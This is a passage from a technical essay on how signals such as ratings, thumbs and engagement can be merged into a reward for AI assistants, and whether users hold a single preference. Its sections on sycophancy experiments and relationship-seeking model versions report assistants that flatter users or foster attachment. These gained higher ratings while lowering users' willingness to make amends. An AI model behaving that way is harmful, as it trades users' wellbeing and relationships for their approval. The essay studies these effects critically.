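which gives loadings of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The model can be ruled out only in odd cases. Correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, for example, would require $\lambda_1^2 = 1.6$, which is impossible because no signal can have more than 100 percent of its variance in common with the factor. A fourth signal brings three more correlations but only one more loading, which leaves two equations to check.

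According to *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), four signals also meet the condition if three share one cause and the fourth has a different cause, however the two causes are related. Suppose session length reflects a user's free time with a loading of 0.8, and free time has a correlation of 0.5 with how much they value the answers. Session length will then correlate with the other signals exactly as if it reflected $\theta$ with a loading of 0.4. To detect the second cause, the developer needs another signal that depends on free time, perhaps return visits, and can then test these two signals together with two of the others.

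A curved relationship between a signal and $\theta$ is also a problem. Google's coding conversations, for example, were longer when the user's sentiment was negative or positive than when it was neutral. If session length rises at both ends of $\theta$, its correlation with ratings could be close to zero even though $\theta$ affects both. Each of the three products would then contain a correlation near zero, so the condition would hold without being evidence of a single preference.

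In real data the products are never exactly equal, so analysts need a test that allows for chance. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) credits Bollen (1990) with extending the standard test to non-normal data and to more than four variables. Both extensions are useful here, since a thumb is either up or down and services often log many signals.

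### The best weights if the model is true

If all the signals do reflect one preference, a weighted sum can keep all the information they contain about it. To see why, suppose the errors follow a normal distribution. The logarithm of the probability of observing a particular set of signals, given $\theta$, is then

$$\theta \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\psi_i}\, s_i \;-\; \frac{\theta^2}{2} \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i^2}{\psi_i} \;+\; \text{terms without } \theta.$$

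The signals affect what we can infer about $\theta$ only through the first sum. If two answers have the same total with weights $\lambda_i/\psi_i$, our best estimate of $\theta$ is the same for both, however much their individual signals differ. Under these conditions, a tie like the one between the two kettle answers would lose no information about the user's preference.

For loadings of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, the error variances are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.84. The best weights are 0.8/0.36, or about 2.2, for each strong signal and 0.4/0.84, or about 0.5, for the weak one. The weak signal has half the loading but gets less than a quarter of the weight, because it also contains more error. The table shows how other weights compare.

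| Weights | Share of the variance in θ that the sum accounts for |
|---|---|
| 2.2, 2.2, 0.5 | 79% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 78% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 72% |
| 1, 1, 4 | 42% |

Here equal weights do worse than ignoring the weak signal. A developer who weights a weak signal heavily, perhaps because it has the most data, can lose about half the available information.

The formula also accounts for missing signals. Its second sum includes only the signals that arrived, so the estimate depends on which ones they were as well as on their total. If $\theta$ also follows a normal distribution, its best estimate is 0.80 for an answer whose only signal is a rating one standard deviation above average, and 1.04 for an answer with all three signals one standard deviation above average. The raw totals are 2.2 and 4.9, so a developer who counts missing signals as zero would give the second answer more than twice the reward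 of the first. The formula corrects for this only if signals go missing for reasons unrelated to $\theta$, which is doubtful for thumbs.

Shared errors can distort the weights even more. Suppose a flattering tone raises both the rating and the thumb without making the user value the answer more, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation between rating and thumb rises from 0.64 to 0.82, and the best weights become about 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5. But if a developer fits the one-factor model to the three correlations, the loadings will be 0.91, 0.91 and 0.35, and the weights 5.0, 5.0 and 0.4. The rating and the thumb then each count about 12 times as much as the third signal, when 3 times would be right. With only three signals, the model fits the correlations perfectly, so the developer cannot detect the mistake from them.

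### Feedback as a noisy choice

A comparison or an edit doesn't naturally come as a number attached to one answer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, therefore describe feedback as a choice. They assume that a person picks from a set of options $C$ and is more likely to pick an option that leads to a higher reward:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(c')}}.$$

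$R(c)$ is the reward of the outcome that option $c$ leads to, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If one option's reward is one point higher than the other's, the person picks it 73 percent of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 95 percent of the time when $\beta = 3$.

To interpret a new kind of feedback, a developer has to specify what the options were and what each would have led to. Jeon and colleagues work mainly with robots. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so they must prefer the robot stopping where it is to what it was about to do. Someone who scolds a robot is usually comparing its behaviour with what they expected, so the scolding shows that the behaviour was worse than expected, but not necessarily bad. A thumbs-down may work the same way when users have come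 to expect excellent answers.

An edit fits this framework easily because it can be treated as a choice of the improved text over the draft. Closing the chat is harder to fit, because users leave both when they are satisfied and when they have given up, and these outcomes have very different rewards. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the set of options is unstated, developers may get it wrong and infer a worse reward.

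Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. This is valid if the pieces are independent once the reward is fixed, which is the one-factor assumption again. Each type of feedback can have its own $\beta$, which works much like a loading, so unreliable feedback counts for less without a hand-chosen weight.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, turned this approach into a training method that combines comparisons, ratings, demonstrations of good behaviour and emergency stops. They tested it in six simulated environments, including small grid worlds and a lunar lander. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores about 100, the joint method scored 100 in a grid world with a cliff. Training a separate reward model on each type of feedback and averaging the results scored 55, partly because the models'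 scales did not match. The joint method still performed well when the researchers corrupted the comparisons, the ratings or the stops, but not when they corrupted the demonstrations.

Baur and colleagues generated all the feedback from a known reward, so their results show that the method can recover a single reward when there is one, but not that people have one. The researchers also corrupted each type of feedback separately. A bias that pushed ratings and comparisons in the same direction, as flattery might, would be harder to correct.

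If there is a single reward, we can ask which feedback narrows it down most. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose without error. Each choice then rules out all weights under which the rejected option would have been better. The ambiguity is the volume of the set of weights that remain.

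The researchers prove that unlimited comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops, apart from degenerate cases. Comparisons can show that the best behaviour beats the alternatives, as a demonstration does, but they can also rank two mediocre behaviours against each other, which demonstrations never do. With only five pieces of feedback of each type, however, demonstrations left the least ambiguity in their example, because a single demonstration shows that one behaviour is better than many alternatives.

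The advantage of comparisons over corrections may not carry over to chat. In the proof, it comes from comparing behaviours with different starting points, whereas a correction always has the same starting point as the original. Chat annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons have the same limitation as edits.

Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. The chat equivalent would be a set of prompts where the longer answer is always more accurate. No amount of feedback on those answers could distinguish a preference for length from a preference for accuracy.

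### Twitter's anchor

All these methods need some account of how value leads to each signal. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) estimated most of this relationship from data by fixing the meaning of a single reaction. They studied notifications that Twitter's algorithms chose to send, such as a message that someone the user follows had liked a tweet. Users could click or open the notification and then reply, retweet, watch a video or take other actions. They could also click "See less often".

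The latent variable $V$ in this model is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not. Milli and colleagues chose "See less often" as the anchor and assumed that a user never clicks it on a notification they value. They made three further assumptions about it:

- Whatever else the user does, the chance of clicking "See less often" differs between notifications they value and notifications they don't.
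- Clicking it does not influence any of the other behaviours in the model, since it is usually the last thing a user does with a notification.
- Once a user has clicked it, knowing whether they had opened the notification first tells us nothing more about whether they valued it.

A simplified example shows how the anchor gives the other behaviours a meaning. Suppose users value half of 10,000 notifications and click "See less often" on 200, all of them among the 5,000 they don't value. The click rate on those 5,000 is 4 percent. Now suppose users mark 1,000 notifications as favourites and also click "See less often" on 4 of them. At the same 4 percent rate, those 4 clicks correspond to 100 notifications that users didn't value. Users valued the other 900, so the probability that they value a notification they marked as a favourite is 0.9.

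This calculation assumes that the 4 percent rate applies to every group of unwanted notifications. The simplest version of the model, called naive Bayes, makes this assumption by treating all behaviours as independent once $V$ is fixed, as in the one-factor model. It failed badly on Twitter's data, producing negative probabilities of value for most behaviours. For example, suppose that 60 of 1,000 notifications that users clicked on also drew a "See less often". At a 4 percent rate, 1,500 of those 1,000 notifications would have to be unwanted, and the probability of value would be −0.5.

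Milli and colleagues then built a network that specified which behaviours depend directly on which others. One version, in which users had to open or click a notification before replying to it, did better, but most behaviours still seemed to lower the probability that the user valued the notification. They found that users tended to click or open a notification before choosing "See less often", probably to see what it was about. When they let the rate of "See less often" depend on whether the user had clicked or opened the notification, the results became plausible. The table shows the probability that a user values a notification, given each behaviour. Milli and colleagues set the negative values to 0 in their main results.

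| Behaviour | Naive Bayes | Network without the link from clicking or opening to "See less often" | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out of notifications | −99.74 | −0.932 | −0.072 |
| Clicking | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opening | −0.366 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watching a video | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replying | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Marking as a favourite | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
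| Retweeting | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |

The full network also captured interactions between signals that a weighted sum would miss. When a user opened a notification from their phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the probability of value was 0.906, compared with 0.685 for opening alone. When they clicked it inside the app and stayed a long time, the probability was 0.641, slightly lower than for clicking alone. Those users were already in the app, so a long stay is weak evidence that the notification was valuable. A weighted sum adds the same amount for a long stay in both cases. So even if there is a single latent value, a weighted sum can lose information about it when the signals depend on one another in ways that value doesn't explain.

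Several of the inputs were the researchers' own decisions: that "See less often" means no value, that users value half of all notifications, and which behaviours can influence which. To estimate how often users click or open notifications that they do and don't value, the researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones that its algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. For example, if users opened 2 percent of the random notifications and 6 percent of the chosen ones, the estimated opening rates would be 2 percent for unwanted notifications and 10 percent for valued ones. Milli and colleagues call this a rough heuristic, because an algorithm trained to get clicks may increase clicks without increasing value.

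Given the decisions, the frequencies of all the behaviours and their combinations in the data determine the values in the table. The 0.932 for replies therefore depends on those decisions and is not a measured share of replies from users who valued the notification. Milli and colleagues mention that people sometimes reply in anger. Their main check was whether the results looked sensible, for instance whether a favourite indicated more value than a click. This is weak evidence, since they had already revised the network to fix results that did not look sensible. A stronger check, which they suggest but did not report, would be whether the estimates predict users' survey answers about the content they value.

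### Whether there is a preference to measure

All these models assume that $\theta$ exists before anyone asks about it. Many psychologists think people often construct a preference when they are asked, and that the question affects the result. For example, people may choose a safe bet over a long shot yet demand a higher price to give up the long shot. Some of the pairs for which Bansal and colleagues got opposite winners from ratings and comparisons may be similar reversals. If preferences are constructed this way, a rating and a comparison need not measure the same quantity, and merging them could produce a number that matches no one's preference.

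A defender of the one-factor model can reply that $\theta$ only has to summarize what a person's reactions have in common, even if no such value is stored in the person's head. If people construct their preferences slightly differently each time, the random variation goes into the errors and mostly averages out. If each format shifts the results in its own way, that should show up in the correlations. With two signals from ratings and two from comparisons, the correlations within each format would be too high compared with those across formats, and the four-signal condition would fail.

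This makes part of the objection testable, and the evidence so far is mixed. Bansal and colleagues' agreement rates suggest that format adds little to ordinary disagreement between annotators. But each of their two reward models beat the other when people judged the answers in the format that model was trained on. Baur and colleagues list context-dependent judgements among the features of real human feedback on which they have not yet tested their method.

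The reply is less convincing when the format or the timing reverses a person's preferences. A developer can use correlations to detect that two signals disagree, but not to decide which one to follow. A person might tap thumbs-up on a confident diagnosis of a rattling car, then regret it a week later when the mechanic finds a different fault. Both reactions are honest, and the developer has to decide which one counts, much as Milli and colleagues had to decide what "See less often" means.

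## When what people engage with differs from what they say they want

A person might open a video app every evening to watch for ten minutes, stay for an hour and regret it each time. This is harder to explain with a single preference than a thumbs-up that someone regrets a week later, because that person has changed their mind. Engagement measures are evidence of what economists call revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do. Ratings are stated preferences, which people report when asked. If the two differ only by random error, a developer can average them. If the person really wants two different things, the average may satisfy neither preference.

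### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it. The guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right.

In their model, a user works through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. The user has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current item, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. A session goes as follows:

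- The reflective self decides whether to visit at all. It takes into account that it won't fully control when the session ends.
- While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ to it on average. Each item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability $q$. Otherwise it has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to it.
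- With probability $p$, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one automatically. The reflective self can end the session only when this doesn't happen.

Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's moreishness. The session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes $1/(1-q)$ items on average, each with a net value of $\bar v - W$. In the second, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs $W$. If the user visits, the expected session length $T$ and utility $S$ are therefore

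$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The platform can observe the session length but not the utility. The table works through four cases with $W = 1$.

| Content | $p$ | $q$ | $\bar v$ | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
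| Drawn out | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10 | 3 |

Sessions grow from 5 items to 8 either when the content becomes more moreish or when it stays interesting for longer. The platform sees the same increase in engagement, but the user's utility falls to 2 in the first case and rises to 8 in the second. If the platform keeps raising moreishness, sessions reach 10 items at $p = 5/6$, where utility is zero. Beyond that point the user stops visiting and engagement collapses.

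Drawn-out content lengthens sessions even when users aren't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chat assistant that spreads an answer over ten messages would have the same effect.

Moreish content can also be more valuable. Suppose that, starting from the original content, every increase of 0.1 in $p$ adds 0.08 to $\bar v$. At $p = 0.5$, session length and utility have both risen from 5 to 6. At $p = 0.75$, session length has risen to 8 items but utility has fallen back to 5, and just below $p = 0.9$ utility reaches zero. So whether engagement is a good guide depends on where the platform starts. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is close to optimal for the user if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

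The model shows that this kind of divergence is possible, but it contains no data on how common it is. It also defines a person's actual preferences as those of their reflective self. Someone who thinks an hour of silly videos is a good use of an evening could reject that definition.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could find out which case it is in by surveying users after sessions, inserting break reminders to see how many people leave, or counting how many people visit. Suppose the value of users' other activities, $W$, is spread evenly between 0.5 and 2. With the original content, everyone visits. With the more moreish content, utility is $10 - 8W$, so only the half of users with $W$ below 1.25 still visit. Their sessions are longer, but average consumption across all users, including those who stopped visiting, falls from 5 items to 4.

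### Tweets that users see and tweets they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking matched what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers compared these with the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

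The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones, and 0.24 more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants also felt worse about their opponents after reading the algorithm's tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations.

Overall, participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking.

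This is good evidence that a ranking can increase engagement without giving people much more of what they say they want. It is weaker evidence that any one person engages with things they say they don't want, because the audit didn't record what participants clicked on and the time-use results come from other experiments on the whole feed. Perhaps some users enjoy angry political tweets and spend longer on Twitter because of them, while others dislike them and scroll past.

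Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had judged. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement algorithm's. But it was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same, but it fell sharply when the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without it. This tie-breaking did not make the feed more one-sided. The simulation was exploratory, and the engagement algorithm had already picked about half of the available tweets, so a platform choosing from millions of tweets might get different results.

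In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) measured both kinds of preference in the same people, American social media users aged 18 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but did not engage significantly more with such posts in the mock feed.

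The study can't be used to estimate how common such a gap is, because Kim and colleagues wanted to know how people explain it, so they left out the four people who showed none and analysed 20 who did. A participant counted as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news when given a minute to browse and later gave that category at most one coin, so one careless tap could be enough to count. But some participants described the problem from experience, including one who had liked a conspiracy post and then got many similar posts they didn't want.

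In interviews, the participants arranged a feed for a fictional young person. They chose more trustworthy sources than an engagement ranking did, and their feeds were about as politically mixed. By contrast, the feeds Milli and colleagues built from people's judgements of tweets for themselves had fewer opposing voices. The samples and posts differed, but so did the question. People may think others should hear both sides while preferring to hear less from their own opponents, so "stated preference" can mean more than one thing.

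### Liking, wanting and wellbeing in chat

Chat assistants raise the same problem, and recent experiments measure several of the relevant quantities separately. The most detailed is a trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They changed the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, to create five versions that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. These ranged from cold and formal to very warm, with claims of feelings and personal experiences. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the versions and had them chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

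The researchers distinguished liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the drive to continue or repeat it. Participants rated how likeable and engaging the assistant was after each conversation. Each week they also reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress. The differences below are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

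| Measure | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | about 11 points higher |
| Engaging, twentieth session | about 4 points higher |
| Helpful, whole month | no significant difference |
| Separation distress, whole month | 6 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |

Over the weeks, participants found the warm versions less engaging and the cold versions more engaging. Separation distress rose for every version, somewhat faster for the warm ones. After the month, neither emotional nor social health differed detectably between users of warm and cold versions. People liked the moderately warm versions most and became most attached to them, while the warmest versions put some people off.

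Kirk and colleagues also classified individual participants. Liking and wanting both rose for 45 percent and both fell for 18 percent. Another 23 percent came to want the assistant more while liking it less. Random variation in people's answers would put some of them in that last group, so 23 percent is not a reliable estimate of how many people were becoming dependent. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the assistant more while liking it less.

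In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an assistant that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. Those with the sycophantic assistant became more convinced that they were right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by about half a point. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total and again finds less willingness to make amends.

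In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report five studies. In one, they asked 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or with none. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic assistant felt better after conversations and found them more helpful. They spent as much time with other people but were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, so the result needs replication.

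In another study, 500 people tried all three assistants without labels and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Fifty-five percent picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

A user could also honestly rate an assistant highly while wanting to stop using it. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions and had them keep diaries. Participants reported better wellbeing, but also described the relationship as a drug they couldn't quit. The study was small and had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the companions caused either effect.

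### When behaviour is the better witness

Developers can't simply trust what people say, either. People describing their ideal feed may include more science and less gossip than they actually enjoy, because they have in mind the person they would like to be. Kim and colleagues used fictional people in their interviews partly to reduce this bias. Memory can also skew what people say. Someone summing up a month with an assistant may remember one infuriating answer and forget 50 useful ones. If a programmer says in a survey that AI tools are useless but keeps most of the code an assistant writes, the kept code is probably better evidence of the assistant's value.

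Behaviour is most convincing when it requires a sacrifice and the person has time to think. Kirk and colleagues worried that self-reports might be biased, so at the end of the study they let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant. About 44 percent did, and their average separation distress was 66, compared with 36 for the rest. This supports the self-reports, though the warm versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, because people also often said goodbye to the coldest version.

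In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, too, some behaviour reflects considered judgement. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, while the impulsive self can prolong the session. Return visits should therefore be better evidence of value than session length, unless people return out of habit or because of a notification. Other behaviour, such as switching on break reminders or deleting an account, may reflect a person's considered view better than a rating given mid-session.

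The interface also affects behaviour. In *Beyond Likes*, Wu and Zhao (2025) had people choose between social media comments. People chose the comment that an AI system had rated more constructive in 51 percent of cases when the screen showed only popularity scores, and in 69 percent when it also showed the AI system's ratings, labelled as expert scores. Seeing an extra number on the screen probably didn't change their underlying preferences that much.

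People also sometimes ask for what seems to harm them. The 55 percent who picked the sycophantic assistant were stating a preference, as were the participants who gave favourable ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. For chat assistants, the more important contrast may be between reactions in the moment and later judgements, whether people express them in words or through behaviour.

### Telling a second preference from noise

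If two signals differ only because of random error, averaging should make them agree more. Suppose ratings and continuations have a correlation of 0.25 across single answers. We sort the answers into many kinds, such as friendly recipes or blunt code reviews, and average each signal over 20 answers of each kind. If both signals reflect one preference equally well, and users value answers of the same kind equally, the averages should have a correlation of about 0.87. If the signals instead reflect two preferences that correlate at 0.5, the averages will have a correlation of about 0.48, and more averaging won't raise it above 0.5.

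But a gap that survives averaging need not reflect a second preference. For example, users may consistently skip the thumbs on a certain kind of answer because the button is hard to reach on a long page. Averaging won't remove this effect, even though it is unrelated to what users want.

A negative correlation doesn't require two preferences either. If longer sessions always meant worse answers, as they might for a coding assistant that keeps failing, session length would be a good signal with a negative loading, and the developer could give it a negative weight. The one-preference model fails when the relationship changes direction. In the table of four kinds of content, longer sessions go with more utility in one case and less in another, so no fixed weight on session length is right for both.

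Kirk and colleagues' trial comes closest to an experimental test of the one-preference model. The difference between warm and cold versions in how engaging people found them shrank by more than half, while the difference in separation distress grew. If both measures reflected one preference, both differences should have grown or both should have shrunk. The result is evidence for two quantities, but it isn't conclusive, because the growth in distress was only just statistically significant and distress rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

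To call what people say they want a preference, we also need some sign that they would act on it when they have the chance to think. A user who stays on late every night but has also set a time limit shows evidence of two preferences. If they only stay on late and sometimes give low ratings, noise or an awkward interface could explain the gap between their ratings and their engagement.

The sycophancy experiments show a harm that none of these comparisons between signals would catch. Quality ratings, trust and willingness to return all rose, but the harm appeared in how people intended to treat someone outside the conversation. A developer who logged only those three reactions could easily take their agreement as evidence that the sycophantic assistant was better.

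## Parallel analysis and other tests for the number of dimensions

The four-signal condition can rule out a single cause, but a developer can't use it to count the causes. It also becomes unwieldy as signals are added, since ten signals contain 210 sets of four. To get a count, analysts usually calculate the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix and work out how many are larger than chance would produce. The standard method is parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965.

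### Horn's procedure

The simplest rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1. When the signals are standardized, each has a variance of 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 explains less variance than a single signal. John McArdle, in a note on Horn's paper for Psychometrika, traces the rule to a 1960 argument by Henry Kaiser. The argument holds for a whole population but does not account for chance variation in a sample.

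In a sample, even unrelated signals correlate slightly. The first component is the combination with the most variance, so it picks up these accidental correlations and its eigenvalue rises above 1. Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, explain that about half the eigenvalues of unrelated variables end up above 1. With $k$ variables and $n$ cases, the largest should be at most about

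$$\left(1 + \sqrt{k/n}\right)^2.$$

For six unrelated signals, this is 1.55 with 100 answers, 1.23 with 500 and 1.02 with 50,000. When Braeken and van Assen simulated eight or more unrelated variables, Kaiser's rule always found more than two factors. Parallel analysis correctly found none about 95 percent of the time.

Horn (1965), in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, proposed using random numbers to estimate how much of each eigenvalue comes from sampling error. Analysts now usually proceed as follows:

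1. Put the data in a table with one row per answer and one column per signal, and calculate the correlation matrix.
2. Calculate its eigenvalues and sort them from largest to smallest.
3. Make a table of the same size in which the columns are unrelated, and calculate its eigenvalues too.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, for instance 1,000, and find the 95th percentile of the first eigenvalues, of the second eigenvalues, and so on.
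5. Compare the first real eigenvalue with the first percentile, the second with the second, and so on. Stop at the first one that isn't higher, and keep the components before it.

For step 3, the analyst can draw random numbers from a normal distribution or shuffle each column of the real data separately. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) describes shuffling as widely used. Shuffling breaks the link between a rating and the thumb on the same answer but leaves the number of thumbs unchanged.

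Horn originally compared each eigenvalue of the real data with the mean of the corresponding eigenvalues from random data. But a first eigenvalue from pure noise exceeds that mean about half the time, so later analysts switched to the 95th percentile. *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality* found the 95th percentile more accurate under almost all conditions, while *Determining the Number of Attributes in Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling* cites three recent simulation studies that found no difference.

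Parallel analysis often finds far fewer dimensions than Kaiser's rule. In Horn's own example, with 65 measures of ability from 297 people, Kaiser's rule gave 16 factors and parallel analysis gave 9. In a set of six AI benchmarks analysed in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the second eigenvalue was 1.49, high enough for Kaiser's rule to keep the second component. Parallel analysis kept only the first, because the 95th percentile of the second eigenvalue in shuffled data of the same small size was 1.92.

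### Two groups of signals

Suppose a developer has six signals for each of 500 answers. Three are evaluative: a rating, a thumb, and the amount of editing (reversed so that a higher value means fewer changes). The other three are session length, follow-up turns and return visits. Signals in the same group correlate at 0.6, and signals from different groups at 0.2. For now, the example ignores that a thumb has only two values.

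The first component is the sum of all six signals, and the second is the evaluative signals minus the engagement signals. Their eigenvalues are

$$1 + 2(0.6) + 3(0.2) = 2.8 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + 2(0.6) - 3(0.2) = 1.6.$$

The other four eigenvalues are each $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. If the correlation between the groups is 0.4 instead, the first two become 3.4 and 1.0. The table compares both cases with approximate values for random data.

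| Eigenvalue | Groups correlate at 0.2 | Groups correlate at 0.4 | Random data, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Second | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Third to sixth | 0.4 each | 0.4 each | below 1.1 |

Parallel analysis keeps two components in the first case and one in the second. A developer would be wrong to conclude from the second result that all six signals reflect one preference. If each group has its own factor, every loading is $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77, and the correlation between the factors is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, so the factors share less than half their variance. The four-signal condition also fails clearly, because with two signals from each group, one product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the other two are 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

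The method misses the second factor because the six eigenvalues must add up to 6. The first is 3.4, so the other five total only 2.6, an average of 0.52. In random data, the first is about 1.2 and the others average about 0.96. The second eigenvalue is therefore compared with a threshold from data in which far more variance remained after the first. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) discusses a related problem called shadowing, in which a very strong factor hides weaker ones.

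More answers would not solve this, but logging more kinds of signal in each group would help. Braeken and van Assen's formulas for groups of equal size imply that the second eigenvalue falls below 1 when the correlation between two factors exceeds $(m-1)/m$, where $m$ is the number of signals per factor. The limit is 0.5 with two signals per factor, 0.67 with three and 0.875 with eight, regardless of the loadings. If the groups in the example correlated at 0.45, the second eigenvalue would be 0.85, and parallel analysis would keep one component even with a million answers.

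### Versions that can find the second factor

Each 1 on the diagonal of the correlation matrix represents a signal's whole variance, including error. The common-factor version of parallel analysis replaces it with an estimate of the variance the signal shares with the other signals, usually the proportion of its variance explained by a regression on them.

When the groups correlate at 0.4, the other five signals explain a share of 0.47 of each signal's variance. Replacing each 1 on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with 0.47 lowers every eigenvalue by 0.53, so the eigenvalues become 2.87, 0.47 and four of −0.13. In random data of this size, the other five signals explain about 1 percent of each signal's variance, and the first two thresholds are roughly 0.2 and 0.1. The second eigenvalue is above its threshold and the third is below its threshold, so this version keeps two factors.

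Something similar happened with real data when Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated 134 language models' abilities on eight safety benchmarks. The common-factor version of parallel analysis kept three factors and the component version kept two. Two of the three factors had a correlation of 0.65, and only two benchmarks defined one of them. The component version tends to miss a factor in these circumstances, but this doesn't prove that three is the right number.

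The common-factor version of parallel analysis can mislead when loadings are below 0.40, according to *Searching for G*, a study of a short reasoning test. *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms* found the component version more accurate overall. A developer with few signals can run both versions and treat a disagreement between them as a reason to look for correlated factors.

Revised parallel analysis instead compares the second eigenvalue with that of random data generated from a one-factor model, the third with that of data from a two-factor model, and so on. In the example, the best one-factor model gives every pair of signals a correlation of 0.48. Its second eigenvalue is 0.52, or about 0.6 after allowing for chance variation in 500 answers. The real second eigenvalue of 1.0 is much higher, so this method also keeps the second factor.

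### Confirmatory models and the general factor

In a confirmatory model, the developer states in advance which signals belong to which factor and checks how well the model reproduces the correlations between them. Two common measures of fit are the RMSEA and the CFI. The RMSEA measures misfit per degree of freedom, with 0 as perfect. The CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which all signals are unrelated, with 1 as perfect. Analysts often look for an RMSEA below about 0.08 and a CFI of at least 0.95.

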